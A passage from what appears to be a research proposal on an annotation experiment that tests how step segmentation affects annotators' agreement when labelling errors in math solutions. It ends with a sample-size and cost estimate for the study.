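| Annotators often choose different clauses, equally often within and between versions | The annotators disagree about the mathematics or the error rule, whatever the segmentation |
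| Annotators mark the same words but give the step different verdicts | They apply the error rule differently, for example when a step corrects its own mistake |

More than one pattern could appear in the same experiment. For example, short steps might lead annotators to reject a claim whose support comes later, while long steps might lead them to miss arithmetic errors. Including some solutions with a known error would help researchers tell these patterns apart, because they could count how often annotators missed the error in each version.

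The experiment would have to be fairly large. If exact-match agreement is around 60%, detecting a 10-point difference between two versions with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 380 pairs of labels per version. A 5-point difference takes about 1,500. These estimates treat the versions as independent samples, so using the same solutions in all three should reduce the numbers somewhat. With 380 solutions, three versions and two annotators per version, the project would need 2,280 annotations. At $15 each, the average He and colleagues paid per item in DeltaBench, that would cost about $34,000.
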